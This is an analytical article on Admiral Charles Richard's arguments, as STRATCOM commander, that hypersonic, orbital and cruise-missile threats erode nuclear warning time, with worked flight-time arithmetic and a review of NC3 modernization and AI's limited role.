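# Admiral Charles Richard on warning, decision time and the speed of nuclear crises

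## Richard's role and the minutes available in a nuclear attack

Admiral Charles Richard led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military headquarters that runs American nuclear forces, from November 2019 to December 2022. He argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were eroding the warning assumed in US nuclear plans, and that the country would have to restore that warning or rearrange its forces to operate without it. His argument concerns the short time between a missile's launch and its arrival, and the even shorter part of it in which a president could choose a response.

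Richard was a submariner from Decatur, Alabama. He had commanded the Navy's submarine forces, directed undersea warfare at the Pentagon and served as STRATCOM's deputy commander (U.S. Strategic Command, *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series*, 2020). He took over STRATCOM from Air Force General John Hyten on 18 November 2019 (U.S. Strategic Command, 2019).

In *Statement of Charles A. Richard*, Richard (2021) listed the responsibilities of his post for the Senate Armed Services Committee as strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, the command and control of nuclear forces, global strike, missile defense, targeting, the assessment of missile threats and military use of the electromagnetic spectrum. In *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, in August 2021, Heinrichs asked him what non-nuclear hypersonic missiles had to do with his command. He answered that his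 fundamental responsibility was strategic deterrence and nuclear operations a separate one. Deterrence in his sense means persuading an opponent that restraint is the better choice, and conventional, space and cyber forces all contribute to it. Nuclear operations means running the bombers, submarines and missiles.

Only the president, not Richard, could order the use of those weapons. Richard did not run the warning sensors either. US Space Command had taken over missile warning by the time of his confirmation hearing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Richard relied on that warning, and Defense News' *Strategic Command boss reveals his No. 1 need for missile defense* (2022) reports his remark that he needed it above all, so that he would know how to posture his forces.

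Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communications links, command posts and procedures that connects the president to the nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. The system must deliver a genuine order even during a nuclear attack and also prevent an unauthorized or accidental launch, and these two requirements conflict in almost every part of the design.

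Richard said in U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021) that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprised 204 systems. They are on the ground, in aircraft and in space, and most also serve conventional forces. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense put the commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in charge of NC3, with a new NC3 Enterprise Center to set requirements and engineering standards. The center reported to Richard but was separate from STRATCOM, and it left purchasing to the military services and defense agencies. Richard was therefore responsible for the system he was describing when he said that nuclear plans assumed a certain amount of warning.

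### From launch to response

A large ballistic missile burns its engines for roughly three to five minutes, and the exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors on satellites in high orbit to detect. The satellites can show that something has launched, from where, and roughly in which direction. Once the engines stop, the bright plume disappears and the warheads coast.

Ground radars then have to detect the warheads, which they can do only once the warheads rise above the radar's horizon. For an intercontinental launch, that happens some minutes after the satellites' first report. Radar tracks give a better count of the objects and a prediction of where they will land. They also provide a check on the satellites, since infrared sensors and radars work on different physics and a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

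In the next stage, assessment, Saltini and colleagues describe how warning sensors pass data to decision-support systems, which combine it with intelligence reports and other communications into one picture of the situation. Officers must judge whether the attack is real, how large it is, what it threatens and who fired. It is easy to tell who fired a missile launched from a known silo field, but much harder if it was launched from the sea.

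If the assessment holds up, the duty officers bring the president into a conference with senior military and civilian advisers, including the STRATCOM commander, to hear what the sensors show and what the response options are. Nobody else has to agree to the president's choice. The president confirms his or her identity with a code, and a command center turns the decision into a short coded order for the forces. Satellites built to survive a nuclear war carry both the president's voice conference and the orders, as Richard told the Senate, and very-low-frequency radio provides another route. Crews then authenticate the order and carry it out.

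### Counting the minutes

The human steps take as long as people take over them, but gravity largely fixes the flight time. After its engines stop, a missile follows part of an ellipse with the Earth's center at one focus. Let θ be the angle at the Earth's center between launch point and target, R the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and μ the constant for the strength of its gravity (398,600 km³/s²). The path that needs the least energy then has

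semi-major axis a = R(1 + sin(θ/2)) / 2

eccentricity e = cos(θ/2) / (1 + sin(θ/2))

flight time t = 2√(a³/μ) × [arccos e + e√(1 − e²)]

The calculation gives a flight time of about 32 minutes to a target 10,000 kilometers away, a representative intercontinental distance, with the warhead rising to some 1,300 kilometers. It gives a little under 12 minutes for 2,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from a submarine 1,000 kilometers off the Pacific coast to the missile silos in Montana. A submarine 1,000 kilometers from Washington could hit the city in about eight minutes. The calculation ignores air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the slower climb under power, so the results are accurate to within a few minutes and do not describe any particular weapon. A missile can also arrive sooner by flying a flatter path than the least-energy one, though this reduces its range.

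The president's share is what remains after everyone else has used theirs:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferring + carrying out the order)

The last item runs from the president's choice until the American missiles are safely clear of their silos. Suppose, purely for illustration, that detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 8, assembling and briefing the conference 5, and carrying out the order 5. For the intercontinental missile:

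32 − (2 + 8 + 5 + 5) = 12 minutes

The submarine's warheads would reach Montana in 12 minutes. With the same 20 minutes of delay, they would arrive at least 8 minutes before the response could leave. If every step took half as long, the president would have about 2 minutes to decide.

The delays stay the same when the flight is shorter, so every minute lost comes out of the president's time to decide. Cutting the 32-minute flight by 6 minutes, less than a fifth, halves decision time from 12 minutes to 6. Late detection also reduces decision time, even if the weapon is no faster. If the first alert comes 10 minutes later than in the example and the other steps take as long as before, the president has 2 minutes instead of 12.

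The subtraction treats the steps as sequential, but in a real crisis they overlap. Aides can start looking for the president before radar has tracked the missiles. This saves minutes, but the president may then be considering a response when only one kind of sensor has indicated an attack.

Warning time and decision time are therefore different, though people often confuse them. Warning time is the interval between detecting an attack and its arrival, which is 30 minutes in the intercontinental example. Decision time is the part of that interval left for a leader to choose, after assessment and consultation and before the orders must go out. It is 12 minutes in the same example.

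### When the deadline applies

This arithmetic assumes that the president wants to fire weapons that the incoming attack might destroy, which in practice means the land-based missiles. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles on duty in fixed silos, according to Heinrichs in the 2021 conversation. In his testimony the following year, *Statement of Charles A. Richard*, Richard (2022) counted them as half of the deterrent available from day to day. An opponent knows where the silos are, so to be sure of using the missiles in a heavy attack on them, a president has to launch under attack, which means firing after the sensors report incoming weapons and before those weapons land.

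Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean the same thing. Richard (2021), in *Address to the Space and Missile Defense Symposium on China's 'Strategic Breakout'*, mentioned the two terms separately when describing the rising readiness of Chinese forces, but defined neither.

A president who is prepared to lose the silos faces no such deadline, because the missile submarines at sea would still be there the next day. Richard testified in 2021 that the submarines assure a response in any scenario, which gives the president significant latitude. In the 2020 U.S. Strategic Command interview, he explained that a single submarine can be found, so confidence rests on the force as a whole, on how many submarines are at sea, where they are and how the Navy operates them. He also told the Senate in 2021 that the silo missiles could survive anything short of a massive nuclear exchange. If that is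 right, a president has no reason to hurry in response to a small attack or a false alarm that looks like one.

Waiting depends on somebody being alive to give the order and on a working link to the submarines. The eight-minute shot at Washington matters more for its threat to the president than for its threat to the silos. It could kill the president before any conference had finished, leaving the country to rely on a lawful successor and on surviving command posts, some of them in aircraft. Warning is useful even to a president who does not intend to fire early, because it gives leaders time to move and bombers time to take off, and bombers, unlike missiles, can turn back. There is a long-running dispute over whether the United States should keep the option of launch under attack, and the 12-minute deadline applies only if the government wants that option.

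### The terms Richard used

Richard's remarks on the subject were mostly about warning. In the January 2021 interview with U.S. Strategic Command's press visitors, he said that parts of nuclear command and control rested on assumptions about "a certain amount of warning", and that the country had to make those assumptions hold or change its posture, meaning how it bases, disperses, protects and readies its forces. That August he told the Huntsville symposium that hypersonic weapons changed the traditional warning timelines for ballistic missiles. A year later, in *Space and Missile Defense Imperatives* (Richard, 2022), he went further and spoke of "decreased warning timelines". The official transcript, *2022 Space and Missile Defense Symposium* (Richard, 2022), prints "increased" instead. This is almost certainly a transcription error, because the same sentence also lists harder attribution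 and a greater threat to US defenses, and the surrounding text has many gaps marked inaudible.

His other term was "decision space", which he used loosely. In the 2021 testimony he wanted to increase decision space by connecting sensors and weapons across the whole military, which comes close to asking for more decision time. In the 2022 speech he wanted to give leaders more of it "by limiting damage from attacks", through dispersal, hardening, redundancy and mobility. These measures don't lengthen a missile's flight, so the leader in the worked example would still have 12 minutes, but letting them run out would be less harmful. Decision space is best read as both the time and the options open to a leader, so it can grow while the number of minutes stays the same.

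Richard did not use the term "decision time" in the two Huntsville speeches or in his Senate testimony of 2021 and 2022. It is an analyst's term, useful for calculating the minutes available, and should not be attributed to him. He came closest in the 2021 testimony, where he wrote that "compressed timelines" for assessing an attack and framing a response raised the potential for error and miscalculation. He was writing about China, which he believed had moved part of its nuclear force to launch on warning.

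## Whether new weapons shorten warning

Richard's case began with hypersonic weapons, which maneuver through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In Huntsville on 12 August 2021, he said that they changed warning timelines and used unusual flight paths to evade detection, and that American ground and space sensors might not be good enough to detect and track them. The claims about timelines and sensors need separate tests, because a new weapon can take as long to arrive as an older one but be detected later.

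### Gliders against ballistic missiles

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles also travel well above that speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress updated in May 2026, a hypersonic glide vehicle reaches its target in minutes where an aircraft would take hours, but it is no faster than a ballistic warhead. It differs from a ballistic warhead in that it can change course after its rocket has released it.

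A glide vehicle stays up because the air gives it lift, but lift comes with drag, which slows the vehicle. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated this slowing for the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. They assumed a mass of one metric ton and 2.6 times as much lift as drag, the ratio that Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated from Pentagon data on the glider's test flights. In the model, the vehicle begins its glide 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometers from the launch point, at a height of 49 kilometers and a speed of 6.1 kilometers per second. A glider that starts at about that speed loses half of it over the next 6,000 kilometers.

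Tracy and Wright then compared the glider with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket. On a flattened path, the warhead arrived well before the glider, and its lead grew with distance. On the usual high arc, which is longer, it arrived a little after the glider. For a target 8,100 kilometers away, their figures imply that the glider would take about 27 minutes, while the least-energy formula used earlier gives about 28 for a ballistic missile. Gliders therefore barely shorten the flight time over intercontinental distances.

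American infrared satellites would see the glider's launch, since it needs the same kind of large rocket as a ballistic missile. After that, they would have to track the glider by its own heat. Tracy and Wright calculated that its surface would be hotter than 1,000 degrees Celsius for much of the glide, and compared its infrared glow with public estimates of the satellites' sensitivity. The older Defense Support Program satellites could follow a glider that started at 6 kilometers per second for its first 19 minutes, which covers about three quarters of its maximum range. A sensor like those on the newer Space-Based Infrared System could follow it until it had slowed to 1.6 kilometers per second. It could then fly another 400 kilometers and turn aside by at most 200, so its possible targets would lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

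Pentagon officials have been more pessimistic. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, reports their view that existing sensors are insufficient to detect and track these weapons, and quotes Michael Griffin, the department's former research chief, as saying that hypersonic targets are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than what the United States normally tracks from high orbit. Griffin's figure does not refute the model, because a glider could be that much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be bright enough to see. But Tracy and Wright had only public estimates of the sensors' performance, and they assumed a satellite directly overhead. They also modeled an old glider, the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, and Breaking Defense (2021) reported that they acknowledged a better design would significantly change the calculations.

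The glider gains most against ground radar, because a low-flying weapon stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. The table shows how long each kind of weapon would be above the horizon of a radar at the target. The figures come from simple geometry and assume a glider that has slowed to about 4 kilometers per second at a height of 40 kilometers, an orbit 200 kilometers up, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour, 50 meters above the surface.

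| Weapon | Flight time | Time in radar view before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile from 10,000 km | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Submarine ballistic missile from 2,000 km | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Glide vehicle from 8,100 km | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Orbital weapon, as tested in 2021 | over 100 minutes | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile from 1,000 km | 67 minutes | under 2 minutes |

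Real warning radars are well forward of the likely targets, especially in the north, so they would detect most of these weapons earlier than the table suggests. The ranking would stay much the same.

In a ballistic missile attack, radar can confirm the satellites' report while there is still time to act. Satellites detect a glider's launch just as early, but radar may not confirm the attack until a few minutes before impact, too late for the president to confer and respond. Officers would have to recommend a response on the satellites' infrared evidence alone or let the time for a response run out. They would also know less about the target, which matters because an attack on the silos and an attack on a single base call for different responses.

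General Glen VanHerck, who led the North American command responsible for warning of such an attack, made the same argument to senators in 2022. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* quotes his testimony that hypersonic weapons are designed to evade ground-based radars. He said that national leaders would lose decision space for keeping the government running and preserving the forces needed to retaliate. Richard's claim about changed timelines holds up in the sense that gliders can delay certainty about what is coming and where it will land, although they arrive no sooner.

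### The six-minute estimate

A far more alarming figure, six minutes, has circulated since 2017, when the policy institute RAND published a study of the spread of hypersonic missiles. Foreign Policy introduced the study by asking readers to imagine a nuclear attack on the continental United States that left the Pentagon only six minutes to respond. Space Symposium 365 described the figure as the warning time, about a quarter of what is available against an intercontinental missile.

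Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017) reports a narrower claim by Richard Moore, a RAND engineer, that hypersonic cruise missiles launched from aircraft could reach their targets in as little as six minutes. That flight time depends on how close the aircraft is to the target. At five times the speed of sound, or roughly a mile per second, a missile covers about 580 kilometers in six minutes. At twice that speed it covers nearly 1,200. If a bomber were detected that close to the American coast, its presence would itself be a warning.

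The six-minute figure makes more sense in the context of the study, which concerns the spread of hypersonic missiles to other countries. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) summarizes the study's main recommendation, that the United States, Russia and China agree not to export complete hypersonic missiles or their major components. Six minutes is a realistic flight time between hostile neighbors a few hundred kilometers apart, but a glider fired from Russia or China at the United States would take more than four times as long.

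### China's orbital test

China's test of 27 July 2021 lasted much longer than any ordinary missile flight. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2022, Richard reported that the weapon flew 40,000 kilometers in over 100 minutes, farther and longer than any previous land-attack weapon. Bloomberg's *U.S. Sees Rising Risk in ‘Breathtaking’ China Nuclear Expansion* called his account the most detailed the United States had given.

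The test combined a glide vehicle with fractional orbital bombardment, in which a rocket puts a weapon on an orbital path and the weapon comes down before completing a full orbit. It flew a distance almost equal to the Earth's circumference, which took more than three times as long as the 32-minute flight of an intercontinental missile. By flight time alone, such a weapon would give the United States more warning than an intercontinental missile.

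Richard nevertheless used the test as a leading example in August 2022, when he spoke of decreased warning, harder attribution and a greater threat to defenses. He did not explain how a longer flight could mean less warning, but there are three good reasons why it might.

An orbital weapon could shorten warning because of both its direction and its height. Missiles from Russia or China normally approach over the Arctic, and American warning radars are positioned to detect them there. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say China could avoid those sensors by sending an orbital weapon over the South Pole. An orbital weapon may also fly much lower. An intercontinental warhead climbs to about 1,300 kilometers, while a weapon in low orbit may be only a couple of hundred kilometers up, so even a radar facing the right way detects it late.

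The last reason is uncertainty about the target. A ballistic missile's landing point is almost fixed once its engines stop. An orbital weapon can come down at many places along its path, and a glide vehicle can then turn away from that path. Infrared satellites would detect the rocket's climb, but the launch of an orbital weapon looks much like a satellite launch. Officers could therefore know about the launch more than an hour before impact but realize only in the last few minutes that it was an attack.

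How much this matters depends on how many orbital weapons a country deploys. A few could hit Washington, a command post or a warning radar with little notice, which might disable the government just before a larger attack, but they could not destroy 400 missile silos. Objects in orbit are also visible, and a country that suspected one was a weapon would have a long time to track it. The test therefore supports Richard's fear of a surprise strike on leaders and sensors better than it supports a fear of losing the whole land-based force without warning.

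Attribution is less of a problem in this case because satellites would detect where the rocket was launched. It becomes a problem if they then lose track of the weapon and a radar detects an object that nobody can match to a launch. Richard had pointed to a related ambiguity in 2021. Russia's Zircon missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and no sensor can determine which one it is carrying in flight.

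The threat that gliders pose to missile defenses has little to do with warning, because evading interceptors does not reduce the president's time to decide. Interceptors work best against a target on a predictable path, and a glider does not follow one. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, found that a glider must keep up its speed to evade the best defenses that work inside the atmosphere, and that drag makes this difficult at long range. In any case, the United States does not count on shooting down a large Russian attack. Richard wrote in 2022 that it relied on its nuclear forces to deter one.

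### Missiles from submarines

Submarine-launched ballistic missiles have the shortest flights, at 8 to 12 minutes in the earlier examples. No glider launched from Russian or Chinese territory comes close to those times. Missile submarines date from early in the Cold War, so American planners had to deal with very short flights decades before anyone fielded a hypersonic glider.

This history supports the skeptics cited by the Congressional Research Service, who say that nuclear-armed gliders add nothing new to the threat from other nuclear missiles. It shows convincingly that hypersonic weapons did not introduce short warning, but it is less convincing on detection. A submarine's ballistic missile gives off a bright plume and then climbs high enough for a radar at the target to see it for 10 minutes of its 12-minute flight. The president has very little time but gets evidence early, from two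 kinds of sensor.

A submarine also has to be close to its target for its missiles to arrive quickly. Richard told the Senate in 2022 that the JL-3 missile allowed Chinese submarines to target the continental United States from protected waters in the South China Sea. Submarines that stay there are safer from the US Navy, but their missiles take about half an hour to reach the United States, like those launched from silos.

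In the August 2022 speech Richard also called a "garden variety" cruise missile on a quiet submarine a very underappreciated threat. It is the slowest weapon on his list, and would take more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometers. But its small booster is far less visible to the satellites than a large rocket, and it then flies just above the water. A coastal radar might detect it less than two minutes before it arrived. Unless someone had been tracking the submarine, nobody would know for certain whose missile it was.

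The cruise missile fits Richard's argument better than the hypersonic weapons do. It is detected late, its origin is uncertain, and it requires no new technology. Its slowness limits how an attacker can use it, because a large salvo would be in the air for so long that someone would probably notice. Radar on aircraft can also look down and detect it from much farther away than a coastal station can. Like the orbital weapon, it suits a small opening strike on Washington or a few command posts.

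### Attacks on the warning system

Richard also listed cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons, which threaten the reliability of warning whatever missile the attacker uses. In the 2021 speech he said that Russian and Chinese cyber activity threatened nuclear command and control, and that attacks that could not be attributed added uncertainty. In the 2022 testimony he counted anti-satellite, hypersonic and orbital weapons among the technologies that put the country at significant risk.

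If an infrared satellite fails during a crisis, officers have to work out whether it has broken down or an enemy has disabled it, which leaves the president less time to decide. They also lose the first of their two sources of evidence. Radar, the second, would still give them several minutes' warning of an ordinary ballistic missile, but it might give them only three minutes' warning of a glider.

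Tracy and Wright's reassuring result therefore depends on the satellites surviving and working properly. An attacker who could blind them would gain far more from gliders than the flight times suggest, and this combination is the most serious version of Richard's argument about several domains at once. But there is little public evidence for it. Richard asserted the threats without describing an actual attack on a warning sensor. In the same testimony, he said he was highly confident that his command could carry out its nuclear mission under advanced cyberattack, because its systems were relatively isolated and had backups.

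### Weapons and tracking satellites in 2026

When Richard testified in March 2022, Russia had already fielded three of the weapons he named: the Avangard glide vehicle, the Zircon missile and the air-launched Kinzhal ballistic missile. That month it announced that it had used the Kinzhal in Ukraine. Of these, only the Avangard has intercontinental range. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had activated the first two missiles carrying it, and the Congressional Research Service cites assessments that Russia will deploy it only in small numbers. Each SS-19 missile that carries one Avangard could otherwise carry six ordinary warheads, so Russia gives up firepower for maneuverability.

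China has deployed the DF-17, a missile that can carry a glide vehicle 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers. It threatens American bases in Asia but cannot reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service lists the orbital system as tested but not as deployed. The United States had no hypersonic weapon in service in March 2026, when an Army general said the first battery was within weeks of being fully equipped. Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) noted that recent Pentagon assessments had called for more testing first. The American weapons are to carry conventional warheads.

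The United States has begun to build a second layer of satellites in low orbit, where they are much closer to the gliders than the existing warning satellites and so better placed to follow a dim target. The Space Development Agency, the Pentagon body that buys most of them, launched a demonstration batch of 28, of which eight track missiles and the others relay data. In February 2024, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability* (Albon, 2024) reported the launch of six tracking satellites, some of them from this group of eight and the rest from a separate Missile Defense Agency project.

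The first operational batch is to have 126 relay satellites and 28 tracking satellites. By July 2026 the agency had launched 63, all for relaying data. DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026) reported that the agency had planned monthly launches but stopped after the first 42 satellites because of hardware and software faults. It resumed on 16 July with 21 more, which Space Systems Command's *U. S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites* describes as part of the communications layer.

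These relays will help pass tracking data to commanders, but they do not watch for missiles themselves. OutRocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, a launch schedule entry, lists one of the five launches of tracking satellites for the first half of 2027. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more tracking satellites for a later batch, for a total of about $1.75 billion. Until the operational tracking satellites are in orbit, satellites built to spot rocket plumes have to follow a glider between its launch and its last few minutes, with help from a handful of demonstration satellites.

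## What Richard wanted done about lost warning

In the January 2021 U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) interview, Richard posed the choice between restoring the assumed warning and changing posture. A reporter had asked about STRATCOM's task, set by the 2019 Missile Defense Review, of working out what command and control the country needed for early warning of hypersonic and other advanced weapons. Richard said the work was on schedule and would feed into a joint design for missile warning and missile defense, along with contributions from Space Command, the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency.

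At Huntsville that August, Richard asked for either "twenty-first century warning" or a posture that accounted for not having it, and he repeated the request in August 2022. He explained the logic best to Heinrichs, saying that warning and posture are related, so having more of one lets a country change the other.

Bombers kept at higher readiness need less warning. A bomber on the ground survives only if its crew can reach it, start it and fly clear before a weapon arrives. If that takes 15 minutes, a base with 12 minutes' warning loses the aircraft. A crew waiting beside a fueled bomber might need only 5 minutes, and a bomber already in the air needs no warning.

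### The early Cold War precedent

Richard cited the early Cold War as a precedent. The United States had no warning then and, as he put it in 2022, "compensated by posture". He told Heinrichs that it did this through the way it used the bases of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

Richard did not discuss the history. In the late 1950s the United States had radars to detect Soviet bombers but none that could give early warning of an intercontinental missile. The first large missile-warning radar, at Thule in Greenland, began operating in 1960. Strategic Air Command spread its bombers over more airfields and kept about a third of them ready to take off within 15 minutes. From 1961 it also kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock. The flights were expensive and dangerous. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in 1968, spreading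 plutonium both times. The Air Force ended the flights after the second crash.

Richard wanted people to remember that a country can manage without warning if it is willing to pay for a different posture. He told Heinrichs that he was "certainly not suggesting" a return to the old arrangements.

In August 2022, Richard listed four posture changes as part of missile defense: dispersal, hardening, redundancy and mobility. Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more places, and hardening may let a target survive a near miss. Redundancy provides a second command post or radio link if the first is destroyed, and mobility makes the attacker's information about a target go out of date. Hardening and permanent dispersal work without warning. Forces that disperse only in a crisis need hours or days of notice, so they still depend on warning, though of a different kind.

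Some changes had already begun. In the same speech Richard said that daily operations for the strategic forces would never go back to what they had been earlier in his tour. During the war in Ukraine, STRATCOM was introducing standard readiness conditions for NC3, which he compared to DEFCON alert levels. Crews of Looking Glass, STRATCOM's airborne command post, also flew continuously for extended periods, which reduced what an attacker could gain from a sudden strike on headquarters.

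### Sensors and shared data

Richard still put warning first. He told senators in April 2021 testimony that ground radars alone, including those still planned, could not provide full warning because of geography and the way future missiles would fly. He proposed to increase decision space with a network "capable of correlating data from any sensor" and of choosing the best-placed weapon to respond.

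Correlating means working out whether two sensors have detected the same object. Suppose a satellite reports a launch and, some minutes later, a ship's radar picks up something unidentified over the ocean. Software projects the missile's path forward and checks whether the object is where the missile should be, moving at a plausible speed. If it is, officers have a second kind of evidence and know where the object came from. With a glide vehicle, they could have this information well before a radar at the target detected anything.

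The method fails if no sensor detects the weapon in the middle of its flight, because there is then nothing to correlate, so Richard also wanted new sensors. In his March 2022 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he welcomed funding for two satellite projects to track missiles from space. One was the Space Development Agency's first operational tracking layer, which has since been delayed.

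The plan also covered defense. In August 2021 Richard said that sharing data across the military would make the best sensor and the best "shooter" available to counter threats to American forces. A successful interception gives leaders more options without requiring a faster nuclear decision.

The Pentagon called this data sharing Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In the July 2020 U.S. Strategic Command interview, Richard said he expected it to overlap heavily, but not completely, with NC3. He said a failure of NC3 would be so serious that some of its equipment had to be reserved for it alone. He compared this to the Navy's 14 missile submarines, which are used only for deterrence.

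### The new command system

Richard's plan for NC3 itself was NC3 Next Generation. He told reporters in the January 2021 U.S. Strategic Command interview that it would never arrive complete on a particular day, the way a new submarine does. STRATCOM would improve the network in increments, using experiments to decide what the next increment should contain.

Increment 1 consisted of programs that already had funding. In the 2021 testimony, Richard said it would improve NC3's position in space, strengthen it against cyberattack and code-breaking, and reduce its dependence on old systems that the military could no longer maintain. It would also let operators reconfigure the network while it was running, so they could use another route if an attack cut one.

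By March 2022 some of this equipment was in use. Richard told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had fielded new terminals for the satellites meant to survive a nuclear war, had started to replace outdated encryption devices and was converting telecommunications from analog to digital. STRATCOM had also deployed a mobile communications set as another way to send orders to the forces.

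Little of what Richard wanted would give a president more time. The clearest exception in the 2021 testimony was an upgrade to very-low-frequency and low-frequency radio, which has a long range but carries data slowly. Richard wanted "more rapid transmission times", among other improvements. In the baseline example, any saving would come from the 5 minutes allowed for carrying out the order. A reconfigurable network would protect time that the president already has. If operators lost 4 minutes finding a route around a broken link, decision time would fall from 12 minutes to 8. Automatic rerouting could prevent most of that loss.

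Richard argued for the new system mainly on the grounds of age and cyber threats. The country would have had to replace the old equipment even without hypersonic gliders. In January 2021 he said that the Minuteman missiles still used a 60-year-old switching system and some drawings for the weapon no longer existed. In 2022 he told senators that maintenance problems were making the old systems less reliable.

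The replacements were also late. In August 2021 Richard complained that he was supposed to get seven new NC3 systems that year but would get two. A year later he contrasted such delays with the development of the Hound Dog, a 1950s nuclear cruise missile. The Air Force received the first production missile about 31 months after issuing the requirement.

### What Richard said about AI

AI was a small part of these plans. The 2021 testimony mentions it once in the NC3 strategy, alongside digital engineering and simulation, as a "critical technology enabler" whose use STRATCOM would expand. Richard did not explain there what AI would do.

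In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2022, Richard said STRATCOM had set up a Command Data and AI Center to apply machine learning to its hardest problems, and was recruiting staff and building computing capacity for it. STRATCOM had also finished a 90-day trial of commercial help and unclassified data from unusual sources. He wrote that the aim was to keep an information advantage over potential adversaries.

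Richard said more about the purpose in Huntsville that August, when asked about stopping missiles before launch and the intelligence this would take. He replied that AI work at STRATCOM and Space Command gave a much better understanding of what an opponent was doing, which provided "a wider window to influence it" and to show the opponent that negotiation was the least bad option.

This window comes before a launch and could last for days, giving a government time to send a warning, negotiate or move its forces. The 32-minute calculation doesn't include that time, so a longer window doesn't give the president more minutes after a launch. It can still help with lost warning, because a commander who learns of preparations early can disperse forces for that crisis instead of keeping them dispersed all year. But a mistaken alert could lead to movements that look to the other side like preparations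 for an attack.

STRATCOM was already doing related work without describing it as AI. In the July 2020 U.S. Strategic Command interview, Richard said his staff had begun producing a formal daily estimate of the risk that deterrence would fail. The estimate drew on what other commands saw in their regions, in space and in cyberspace, and on STRATCOM's best attempt to imitate the opponent's reasoning. He acknowledged that it applied an analytic method to something "fundamentally subjective".

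In his testimony, Richard came closest to addressing human control when he pledged to the Senate Armed Services Committee that STRATCOM would follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. These require people to exercise judgment over AI systems and to be able to switch off one that misbehaves, but they cover all military AI and have no special rule for nuclear launch. Richard had endorsed presidential control in January 2021, though in answer to a question that was not about AI. A reporter asked whether he would carry out an order from President Trump to strike Iran with nuclear weapons. He said that he would follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, and that he recommended no change to a system that had worked for 70 years.

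Since retiring, Richard has argued for faster adoption of AI. Grant, in *Navy Admiral Pushes Pentagon To Use AI Tools Now*, summarizes an article Richard wrote with Anshu Roy, founder of the AI company Rhombus Power. They called AI "ready now" and said that national security planners already used it to combine early indicators and warn of threats much sooner than before. Like his 2022 remark, this concerns warning before an attack. To deal with errors, they recommended openness about the inputs, humility and a rigorous process of judgment. In March 2026 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that advises the Pentagon, announced that Richard had become its president (IDA 2026).

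### How many minutes faster processing could save

Richard never estimated how much time faster processing would save. Software that sorts and interprets sensor data would mainly shorten assessment, which takes 8 of the 20 minutes of delay in the baseline example. The table shows the president's decision time if assessment took 8, 4 or 0 minutes. A negative number means the weapon arrives before the response can leave.

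| Case | Assessment takes 8 minutes | 4 minutes | No time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, detected promptly | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| The same missile, detected 10 minutes later | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Submarine missile from 2,000 km | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Glide vehicle, if officers wait for a radar at the target | −15 | −11 | −7 |

Halving assessment time adds 4 minutes of decision time in every case. For a missile detected promptly, that is an increase of a third, which would be worthwhile. But even instant assessment would save only 8 minutes, which is not enough to make up for detection that comes 10 minutes late.

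The actual time saved would probably be less. Part of the 8 minutes is spent waiting for the warheads to rise above a radar's horizon, and faster computers can't shorten that wait. If it takes 5 minutes, perfect software would save the other 3, giving the president 15 minutes instead of 12.

The glide vehicle shows why Richard was right to put sensors first. A radar at the target detects it only for the last 3 of its 27 minutes. Conferring and carrying out the order take 10 minutes, so the response would be 7 minutes too late even if a computer read the radar instantly. If a tracking satellite confirmed the glider 10 minutes after launch, as its glide began, and assessment took no time, the president would have 7 minutes to decide. With the usual 8 minutes of assessment, the response would be a minute late even if the president decided instantly. To have time to decide against the glider,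 the president needs both the satellite and the faster processing.

### STRATCOM since Richard

Air Force General Anthony Cotton, who took over from Richard in December 2022, was much more explicit about the limits of AI. In August 2024 he told reporters that AI could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. The Washington Times (2024) reported that STRATCOM had no plans for an automated launch system like the one in the film *WarGames*.

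That October Cotton said that AI would enhance nuclear command and control, citing growing threats, cybersecurity concerns and more sensor data than people could handle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes him as saying that AI could give leaders more "decision space" but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He took up Richard's term and added an explicit rule that Richard's testimony had lacked. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he also wanted AI to help make NC3 more resilient, which is closer to Richard's argument about aging equipment than to saving minutes.

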